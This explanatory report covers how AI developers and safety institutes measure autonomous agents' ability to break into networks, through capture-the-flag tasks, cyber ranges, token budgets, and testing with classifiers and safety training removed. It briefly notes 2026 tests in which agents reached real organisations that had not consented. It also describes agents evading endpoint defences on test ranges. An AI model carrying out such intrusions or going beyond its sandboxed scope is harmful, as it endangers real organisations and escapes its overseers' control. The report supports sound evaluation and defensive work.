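# How AI developers test whether autonomous agents can break into real computer systems

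## What the tests measure, and on which version of a model

Before AI developers release a new model, they test how well it can break into computer systems. In the most demanding tests, testers give an AI system a target and a goal, then measure whether it can carry out a network intrusion from start to finish without human help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the largest developers, run hacking tests themselves or with outside firms and institutes that build or run tests for them. Nearly all planned tests use simulated networks, but in 2026 several tests reached real organisations that had not agreed to take part.

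The practice is only a few years old. Britain's AI Security Institute began its own work on the subject in 2023 by questioning models in a chat, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In 2024 the best models could barely finish beginner-level tasks. By the spring of 2026 the institute was having models attempt simulated attacks of more than thirty steps.

### The agent and its task

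A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To attack a computer system, it has to be part of an agent, which is a model that software runs in a loop with tools so that it can act on a computer over many steps without human input between them. The agent issues an instruction, reads the result and picks the next instruction. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps and enforces a budget, usually in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. It takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

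Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose six members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Meserole treated the model, the harness, the environment and the tools as separate layers for security purposes, because the model and harness fail in ways that are hard to predict, while the environment and tools allow firm controls. The same division helps in interpreting a test score, which applies to a model in a particular harness with a particular budget and can change if any of these change. The AI Security Institute, for instance, expected the model it tested in April 2026 to get further with more than the 100 million tokens it had.

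An intrusion into an organisation's network usually has several stages. The attacker first gets in, often through a machine of little value, and then gains rights that the initial access did not give. They use those rights to move between machines until they reach the one they need, where they pursue their goal, such as copying data or taking control of the whole network.

Many tests cover only part of this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model is given a fictional scenario and told that a secret piece of text, the flag, is on another machine. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag, and the testers don't prescribe a method. Human security specialists train on the same kind of exercise. These tasks are easy to score because the agent either produces the flag or doesn't. A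 cyber range is a larger setup, a simulated network of several machines where testers can lay out all the stages of an intrusion.

The AI Security Institute built ranges because even expert-level capture-the-flag tasks test skills in isolation. A real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and takes human experts hours, days or weeks. Some of the added difficulty comes from the number of steps. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each step would finish a 32-step attack, the length of one of the institute's ranges, about 19% of the time (0.95³²). With a 99% chance per step, it would finish about 72% of the time.

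That calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the agent has one try at each, and neither is quite true. An agent can often retry a failed step, which helps it. But it also has to keep track of what it finds, since something from step four may matter only at step twenty. And it has to choose among leads that may all go nowhere, whereas a capture-the-flag task is guaranteed to contain a weakness. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that the institute tested in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks but finished the 32-step range in only three runs out of ten. That gap is consistent with the calculation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of chaining steps, because the two sets of tasks differ in more than length.

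Chaining also makes failures hard to interpret. If an agent gets stuck while looking for wider access, the testers get no evidence of how well it would have moved between machines.

### What depends on the results

Developers test because they have tied decisions to the results. Each member of the Frontier Model Forum has published a safety framework, a document that sets out how the company will handle severe risks. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common pattern: the developer names a risk, sets a capability threshold for it, tests whether a model has reached the threshold, and adds safeguards if it has. All the members list advanced cyber threats among the key risks, though the Forum concedes that thresholds for these threats can be difficult to set and to test.

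OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* has a High and a Critical threshold. Its newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, which responds to Californian and European law, has three tiers for cyber offence, the highest of which matches the Critical threshold almost word for word. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has a single cyber threshold. The 8 July version of Anthropic's best-known safety document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but none for cyber offence. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with SB 53, California's law on transparency in frontier AI.

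| Developer | Cyber threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 1 | The model offers no more than public resources do, or gives material technical help to active operations that use known methods | Safeguards in proportion to the risk |
| OpenAI, tier 2 | The model gives small organisations substantial help in scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable level |
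| OpenAI, tier 3, and Critical in the Preparedness Framework | With tools and no human intervention, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them; or, given only a goal, it devises and executes a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish | Under the Preparedness Framework, safeguards during development as well as before release |
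| Google, "Cyber uplift level 1" | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | A reasoned safety case before external release; stronger protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | A system of tiers for cyber offence; no cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy | Mitigations under the compliance framework |

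OpenAI's tiers mostly describe what a model can do, which a test can approximate fairly closely, though deciding what counts as "hardened" takes a good deal of judgement. Google's threshold is defined by added expected harm in the world. A simulated network can't measure that, so someone at Google has to argue from a test score to the harm. To allow for this, Google also sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on test results and expert opinion and are meant to flag a model before it reaches the harm threshold.

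The two companies also differ on when safeguards must start. OpenAI requires them during development for any model rated Critical, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google requires measures against misuse, such as monitoring users, only for external deployment, but it requires protection for the weights earlier.

Neither company judges a model by test scores alone. OpenAI says some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it has. After a high score, OpenAI gathers more evidence through expert testing, outside evaluations and consultation. When doubt remains, it has treated the model as having reached the threshold as a precaution.

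In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, at High. Without waiting for proof that Astra could do what the threshold describes, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, monitored every use of it as an agent, and tightened the isolation of its test environments.

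A test meant to rule out a capability has to be hard enough for a strong model to fail, and developers have had to keep replacing theirs. Anthropic began in February 2025 by running Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. According to Meserole, Claude Mythos Preview later became the first model to complete all of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an analysis from June 2026, reports that scores on several older benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they hid how much better Mythos Preview was than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into working attacks. The gap showed only on newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 on ExploitBench and CyberGym, which measure whether a model can find new vulnerabilities, and on real software, including the Firefox browser. By July, Anthropic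 was reporting five benchmarks for Claude Opus 5, having dropped CyberGym and added ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. Most of the added tests measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws, which is one half of OpenAI's Critical threshold. For the other half, carrying out a whole intrusion, Anthropic has also used the AI Security Institute's ranges.

### Three versions of one model

A score also depends on which of the model's safeguards the testers left in place. Anthropic trains its models to decline harmful requests. It also monitors its publicly released models for misuse and adds cyber classifiers, which block prohibited hacking activity. Testers can use a version without the classifiers, or one without both the classifiers and the safety training.

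Anthropic sometimes tests a "helpful-only" version of a model, which lacks the safety training. This version rarely refuses, so a failed run mostly reflects a lack of ability or a poor harness. A model can also have its safety training but run with the classifiers and monitoring off, as all three Claude models did in the company's July 2026 investigation. The released product has the safety training, classifiers and monitoring.

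Results from a safety-trained model without classifiers are the hardest to interpret, because they depend on both the model's ability and its willingness to attack. One of the models in the July investigation stopped an attack of its own accord after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic wants this behaviour, but a scoring program that looks only for the flag would have counted the run as a failure. It is hard to tell from outside how much refusals lower scores in ordinary tests. The effect is probably small where the prompt presents the task as a simulation, since the model then has little reason to refuse.

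"The released product" can now mean more than one thing, because what a Claude model will do depends partly on who the customer is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports their test results at release, describes two products with the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with cyber classifiers, and Mythos 5 without them to a small number of vetted partners that defend critical software. Later releases have kept this pattern and added to it. The rules for Fable 5.1 block the same risky exchanges as those for Fable 5, except that Anthropic relaxed them to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code. On its page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a model open only to vetted organisations, Anthropic also invites security teams to apply for advanced cyber capabilities on several of its models.

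### The case for switching the filters off

Developers usually run their capability tests without cyber classifiers. Anthropic says it does this to measure what the underlying model can do.

1. The developer needs the result in order to decide which safeguards the model requires. For that it has to know what the model could do without them.
2. Safeguards can fail, and some users never meet them. The ability behind the filter is therefore part of the risk even when the filter works well.
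3. A filter that interrupts a run produces a failed run, whatever the agent might have achieved.
4. Switching the filter off doesn't make the agent any less able. On the same tasks, with the same harness and budget, the unfiltered model should score at least as high as the filtered one.
5. So if the unfiltered model falls clearly short of a threshold, the filtered one falls short too, and the developer can rule the threshold out for both.

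There is good evidence that safeguards can fail. Anthropic judges in the *System Card* that breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards is extremely difficult, "though not impossible". Google adds that someone who steals a model's weights may be able to remove all of its safeguards. Fable 5 is also an unusually clear example of the problem with interrupted runs. When its classifiers detect cyber activity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over, so a hacking test on Fable 5 would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

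The unfiltered score is often called an "upper bound", which is accurate only for what the filtered model would do in the same set-up. The model might do more for someone with a better harness, a bigger budget or months of practice at getting results out of it. OpenAI states that it treats a single round of capability testing as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". Google tries to narrow the gap between test results and what users could achieve by testing with the kind of supporting software and computing power that real users are likely to have. Because the threshold concerns what the model can do for a skilled user, a developer that wants to show the model doesn't reach it needs a score well below the threshold, not just under it.

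A test meant to show what a model can do when nothing holds it back should remove the safety training as well as the classifiers, because an attacker who can get round a filter may also find a way past the model's refusals. This argument favours testing the helpful-only version. Testing a safety-trained model without classifiers is a reasonable compromise only if the model seldom refuses the tasks in the test, which the developer can check by running both versions on a sample of them.

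Turning the classifiers off for a test removes a layer of protection against the agent being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that such testing is safe only with proper containment, and says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did in the 2026 incidents.

### Whether the result describes anything the public can use

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development. Fable 5, the version on general sale, performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on such work, so readers would be wrong to conclude that anyone with a subscription has Mythos 5's ability. One can therefore object that an unfiltered score describes a product most people will never use, and that the developer is alarming the public with a number that measures the wrong thing or, less charitably, using it as advertising.

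A developer has to estimate two kinds of risk, which Google's framework calls inherent and residual. Inherent risk is what a model might contribute to harm without mitigations. Google estimates it first, and the unfiltered score is evidence only for this risk. Residual risk is what remains once the mitigations are in place, and it depends on how well they hold up, how widely the company releases the model, and what other public models already offer. The developer needs the first estimate to make the second, because a filter that one determined attacker in a thousand can defeat may be adequate on a weak model but inadequate on one that can take over a company's network.

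Results from testing only the released product would also quickly become outdated. A new way around the filter, or a deliberate rule change like the one for Fable 5.1, alters what the public can do with the model without any change to the weights.

Developers can answer this objection by testing the safeguards separately from the model's capabilities and publishing both results. The *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does this. Besides the capability tests, it covers attempts to break the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's own staff, the AI Security Institute and other outside testers made these attempts, as did participants in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic also marks which of the two configurations each result comes from. If a developer publishes only the unfiltered score, the objection stands, because nobody outside the company can work out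 how much of that ability reaches an ordinary user.

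## Simulated networks as targets

The hardest cyber range on which the AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results is Zero Energy. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in eleven of twelve, with the remaining run stopped by an unrelated infrastructure fault. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards off.

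In April, the strongest model AISI had tested completed a much easier range in three runs out of ten. Comparing the two results requires knowing how the networks differ, because the people who build a range decide what an attacker can find and what defenses are in the way.

### A hardened network with no planted route

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the network has three parts, for corporate business, system management and research, each with its own directory of accounts. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. The company's administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and endpoint protection (software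 that watches each computer for malicious activity) runs automatically.

The agent starts on a machine with ordinary security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no company account. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, which it proves by recovering a specific administrator credential. AISI gave the agents only this objective.

In a typical range, the builders plant weaknesses and check that they connect, so a solution exists and a failed run is the agent's failure. AISI planted no route into Zero Energy. Had all three models failed, it would have been unclear whether the models were too weak or the network had no way through. The successes show that a route exists, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are evidence about its ability. To get in, the models had to do something close to security research. According to AISI's technical report,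 as quoted by Zorz, they formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models solve this range every time, so they now differ on it only in time and cost. A test with many scenarios shows finer differences between models. CyScenarioBench measures whether a model can carry an attack through from planning to completion and recover from setbacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success on this benchmark rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On Zero Energy, the same two models scored 0% and 100%.

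Several features of the range made the agents' work easier than it would be in a well-run company. It had no security staff, and no person or other AI responded to alerts. AISI had to turn off one group of Windows protections because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was also small and entirely on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now depend on cloud services for at least part of their security.

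A configuration mistake in the range matters more than any of these for interpreting the score. It let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the successes are good evidence that the models can attack hardened internal systems but much weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. AISI disclosed the flaw itself. It also explained that its scores might be too low, because a better harness, a larger budget or a human steering the agent could each have improved them. The NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Given the median, the five hours in that headline presumably refers to one of the faster runs.

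### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Models did poorly in early tests of this kind. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) had Meta's Llama 3 405B attempt the phases of a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows virtual machine. The model failed to exploit the machine or maintain access to it. AISI then built two ranges, which it used as its standard measure until harder ones became available.

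"The Last Ones" is a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and the planted route to the data has 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, describes the original set-up. A simple harness gave the agent a standard collection of security tools plus some specialised ones, and condensed the record of earlier steps whenever it grew too long for the model to read. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens.

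"Cooling Tower" simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that operates physical equipment. In both ranges the agent starts with access to the network, so neither tests how an intruder would get that access.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in April that both ranges also lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that an agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. When a model first completed The Last Ones in full, AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access.

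AISI counts how many of the 32 steps an agent completes and averages this over the runs. The steps fall into nine milestones, and plotting progress against tokens shows where the agents get stuck. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, the count distinguishes an agent that fails at step 3 from one that fails at step 30. But the steps aren't equal units of work. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

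AISI's own paper on the two ranges, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, makes it possible to estimate how unequal they are. The best run in the paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, which corresponds to about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need for the whole attack. The first 22 steps would then take an expert some 16 minutes each, and the last ten about 48 minutes each. An agent that has done 69% of the steps has done about 43% of the work. (AISI's later publications put the whole attack at roughly 20 hours. A different total changes these figures but probably not the pattern.)

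In April, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps over ten runs. Three of those runs reached step 32, the final step, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished, averaged 16. The new model was therefore slightly ahead even in the runs it failed, but most of its lead came from the three in which it got past the hard stretch and finished.

### What a larger budget buys

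The paper compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Given the same number of tokens, each generation did better than the one before. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. Every model also got further when it could use more tokens, and performance rose log-linearly with no sign of levelling off.

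"Log-linear" means that multiplying the budget by a given factor always adds the same amount to the score. An agent that completes four steps with 1 million tokens and seven with 10 million would complete ten with 100 million. As a formula,

steps = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(tokens),

where *b* is the number of steps gained each time the budget grows tenfold. In this example *b* is 3. The first extra three steps cost 9 million tokens and the next three cost 90 million, so progress continues but gets steadily more expensive.

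Opus 4.6 fits the description fairly well. It averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and, in AISI's April results, 16 steps with 100 million. That makes *b* about 6, so each doubling of the token budget adds a little under two steps. This gain is also close to the largest in the paper, which was 59% for a tenfold increase in tokens. The operator needs no technical skill to get it and only has to pay for a longer run.

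The formula also shows why a larger token budget alone would not have got Opus 4.6 to the end. It was 16 steps short with 100 million tokens. At about six steps per tenfold increase, it would have needed nearly 400 times as many tokens, or close to 40 billion. That estimate is unreliable because it extrapolates so far, particularly when the later steps are harder. But it gives a sense of how much a better model helps, since Mythos Preview finished the range three times within 100 million tokens.

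These numbers make money look like a bigger obstacle than it is. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The cheaper runs did not get as far. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking. AISI adds that it can't tell from a stall alone whether the agent lacks the skill for one particular step or is bad at following a long plan.

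An attacker can use a budget for one long run or many short ones, and the better choice depends on why runs fail. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of completing a network, twenty independent runs have about an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the model always fails because it can't do a particular step, twenty runs are no better than one. The 88% estimate is also too high outside an undefended test range, because each failed intrusion into a real network would give its owner a chance to notice.

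Later work at AISI found that small budgets distort comparisons as well as lowering scores. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled human would take to do the task. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget under 30 million tokens, so a test of that range with a 10-million-token limit would have recorded every model as failing.

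Newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a low token limit understates the progress between them. AISI measured this on its shorter, self-contained hacking tasks using a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% success. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

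A low token limit can still be useful on some tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeeded so often on the short tasks that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon for those models. The limit understates every model's ability, but it lets AISI compare this year's models with last year's. A low limit is poorly suited to testing whether an agent can complete an intrusion at all, and AISI uses the large token budget on its ranges.

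A higher token limit doesn't explain the latest jump. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its runs would have fit within the limit AISI set for The Last Ones.

### From the first completion to saturation

None of the seven models in AISI's paper finished either range. On Cooling Tower, the newest averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run got past the third. The paper still describes this as progress, because earlier models had not reliably completed any steps there.

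In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did three times. It failed on Cooling Tower, but AISI warned that this did not show it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones, in two out of ten runs according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

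The May update gave higher figures for both models. AISI had received a newer checkpoint (a later saved state) of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six runs out of ten and Cooling Tower in three, the first time any model had completed the industrial range. GPT-5.5's figure for The Last Ones rose from two to three. With ten runs per model, that change means very little, but Mythos Preview's rise from three to six, together with its completions of Cooling Tower, is harder to put down to luck. As AISI pointed out, the product's name had stayed the same, so estimates of what the best models can do may shift without a new release.

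In July, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed The Last Ones in one of ten runs. Its built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Four publicly released closed models had already finished the range by then. But Moonshot AI was about to publish Kimi K3's weights, so for the first time anyone would be able to download a model that had finished the range and run it without supervision.

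| Reported in 2026 | Model | The Last Ones: full completions | The Last Ones: average steps of 32 | Cooling Tower: full completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 | None |
| Before the May update | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | – | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | – | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| July | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 | – |
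| July | Most capable US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | – |

An average of 28.5 steps out of 32 leaves little room to tell strong models apart. AISI predicted in April that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the best models, and promised hardened ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has the hardening and the endpoint protection. Its results completely separated GPT-5.6 Sol from that model's successors, but two models already solved it on every attempt in the first published results.

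### Many small networks instead of one large one

AISI has very few ranges, a limitation that a larger budget doesn't fix. Experts build each one by hand. A model may do well on The Last Ones because it happens to be good at exploiting the particular weaknesses in that network. AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its much larger set of short tasks.

*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project of Peking University, Huawei and Southeast University, used AI agents to build its networks. It began with 257 software environments, each containing one publicly known vulnerability. Agents attacked each environment separately and recorded what access the attack needed and what access it provided. This worked for 239 of them. The builders needed these records because some attacks can't follow others. For example, a flaw that only lets an intruder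 read files doesn't help if the next attack requires running commands.

The system then linked the vulnerabilities into chains of three. It considered 23,789 proposals and rejected all but 1,840 because the access gained at one step didn't meet the requirements of the next. An agent with instructions for each vulnerability then attacked every remaining network from start to finish. It succeeded on 1,148, which make up the RangeBench benchmark. They contain 287 attack chains, each in four versions that differ in how many other machines surround the route.

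Every network in RangeBench has three layers with one vulnerable machine in each, and an agent can reach a deeper layer only after breaking into the one before. A hidden objective on each vulnerable machine records how far the agent got. RangeBench can therefore measure how often agents that break into a network also get through the rest of it, over hundreds of different routes, which The Last Ones can't measure well. Each agent had one run per network, with at most 300 turns and one hour.

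| Model | First machine | All three machines | Share of successful entries that went on to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Jiang and colleagues stress the last column. Between a quarter and nearly half of the runs that broke into the first machine failed later, which they call a "sustained-compromise gap". For all four models, though, the first machine stopped more runs than the other two combined. GPT-5.6-Luna failed at the first machine in 56% of its runs and at a later one in another 21%. Kimi K3's losses after the first machine seem to reflect the need to complete several steps in a row, rather than the attack getting harder with depth. It reached the second objective in 64.2% of runs, which is 87% of those that had reached the first,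 and then went from the second to the third at the same 87% rate.

The information testers gave the agent affected its success much more than depth did. The scores in the table come from runs in which the agent knew the network's layout, the services to attack, the catalogue numbers of the vulnerabilities and any credentials it needed. With only an entry address and an objective, Kimi K3's success rate fell from 55.7% to 15.4%. Adding the layout raised it only to 20.1%, so most of the benefit came from the list of services and vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities were all public, and the agents may have recognised some from their training data.

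The size of the surrounding network mattered less. Each model scored around ten percentage points lower with about 50 visible machines than with about 7, although the agents made between 51% and 74% more tool calls. The nominal one-hour time limit may explain part of this drop. In the largest networks, the median run lasted 60 minutes for GLM-5.2 and nearly 64 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, so many runs probably ended because time ran out. AISI's findings on budgets suggest that some of them would have succeeded with more time.

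GPT-5.6-Luna's median run lasted only 27.4 minutes, and it used far fewer tool calls than the other three models. The benchmark counts refusals and early stops as failures, which may partly explain its low score. It would therefore be a mistake to rank the four models by ability on these figures alone.

Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro have also attempted The Last Ones. Kimi K3 did best of the three on RangeBench, finishing 55.7% of its runs, but it finished only one run in ten on The Last Ones. Completion rates mean very little without a description of the network. RangeBench gives a model an hour to exploit three known vulnerabilities and describes each one. The Last Ones has 32 steps and a large budget, and the model has to find the weaknesses itself.

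RangeBench also leaves out routes that an AI agent couldn't follow, because it includes only networks that the agent had already broken into with instructions. When Kimi K3 retried 150 of the rejected networks, it completed 12, which suggests that the selection removed some good networks but not many. The routes are all linear and use publicly known flaws. The task is different in a problem like Zero Energy's, where no one has planted flaws for the agent to find.

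### Adding a defender

None of the ranges above have active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests of offensive ability should include environments that do. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) takes a step in that direction with an openly available set of ranges that have defensive software on the target machines. The agents tested could sometimes alter their attacks to get past the defences, but they were still far from reliable over a whole intrusion. Their results also varied considerably between runs, and they left warning signs when under defensive pressure.

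Defensive software follows rules written in advance. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) went further and added a second AI agent to defend the network. While the attacker works, the defender closes weaknesses, looks for signs of intrusion and responds to them. The team ran the attacker on the same networks with and without a defender and compared its scores to measure the defender's effect.

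When the networks had no defender, the attacking agent did well on most of them. It fully solved one commercial training lab in 77 minutes and captured 52% of the flags in a larger one with 15 machines. On eight scenarios from MHBench, an open-source range platform, it captured 67 of 164 flags. It took complete control in every professional exercise the team tried, including some designed for military clients.

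The team compared three ways of placing the defence on MHBench:

- one agent on a single machine that sits on an important path through the network;
- a separate agent on every machine, each protecting only its own;
- one agent with full administrative rights over all the machines.

With the most effective arrangement, the attacker went from capturing every flag to capturing none in networks of 6 and 30 machines. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none. In an enterprise exercise, the defender did not keep the attacker out, but the attacker took about three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

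These effects are large and the comparison is sensible, but a score of zero may overstate the defender's ability. A range with a planted route can be easy to defend, because closing one weakness on the route breaks the whole chain. Part of the drop may therefore come from fixing weaknesses in the network rather than from catching an intruder. The scoring also counts only flags and compromised machines, so a defender loses no points for disrupting a service that employees would need. In a real company, defenders also have to keep services running during an attack, which is much harder than switching them off.

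On MHBench, a small model called alias2-mini defended as well as Claude Opus 4.6, even though it captured no flags there as an attacker. One would expect this if defending those networks mostly meant closing known weaknesses quickly. In the enterprise exercise, which demanded more judgement, alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but then failed to replace the stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

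Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also argue that ranges of this kind won't become too easy as models improve, because the attacker and the defender draw on the same advances. This would solve the problem that AISI keeps running into, but only if progress helps both sides about equally, and their own results show that the balance varies with the network. Scores would also be hard to compare over time. If the defender gets better every year, an attacker that scores 40% two years in a row could have become much more capable. Testers can avoid that by keeping the same defender, but then strong enough attackers will eventually beat it every time and the range will need replacing like any other. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues work partly for Alias Robotics and CYBER RANGES, two companies with a commercial interest in the result. CYBER RANGES sells the kind of exercise that they say AI defenders would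 improve.

Even with these reservations, the experiment shows that scores from tests without an active defender leave out a lot. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted more than 15 hours. Automated protection was running, but nobody was there to act on an alert. A human or AI defender would have had most of a day to notice the attack.

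## What counts as a successful intrusion

The AI Security Institute's April 2026 scores for Claude Mythos Preview can give different impressions when read separately. The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which suggests that it usually succeeds. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, or about two-thirds, but it finished all of them in only three of ten attempts, which suggests that it usually fails.

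Any such score depends on what the testers count as success in a single run and how they combine the results of several runs.

The simplest way to judge a single run is to check whether the agent retrieved the flag, which is stored in a file on the target machine. This check doesn't show how the agent got the flag, and an agent that takes over the machine but never opens that file scores zero.

Testers can give credit for partial progress by counting the steps an agent completes, but only if they know the route in advance. Zero Energy has no planted route, so there is no list of steps to count. An agent that finds a shorter route than the builders intended may also lose credit for the steps it skipped.

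Full-chain completion is the measure closest to what an attacker would want. But a run that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first, and weak models score zero on every run.

Testers usually combine runs into an average success rate, the share of runs that succeed, which hides how the successes are distributed across tasks. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reports an example from software work in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent using GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate of around 50% can therefore mean that an agent reliably completes some tasks and consistently fails at others.

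Testers can also measure whether a model succeeds at least once in several attempts. When journalists report that a model has "solved" a range, they usually rely on this measure without saying so. It suits an attacker who can retry freely. But scores rise with the number of attempts and soon stop distinguishing between models. In ten independent runs, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success, and one that succeeds 60% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once.

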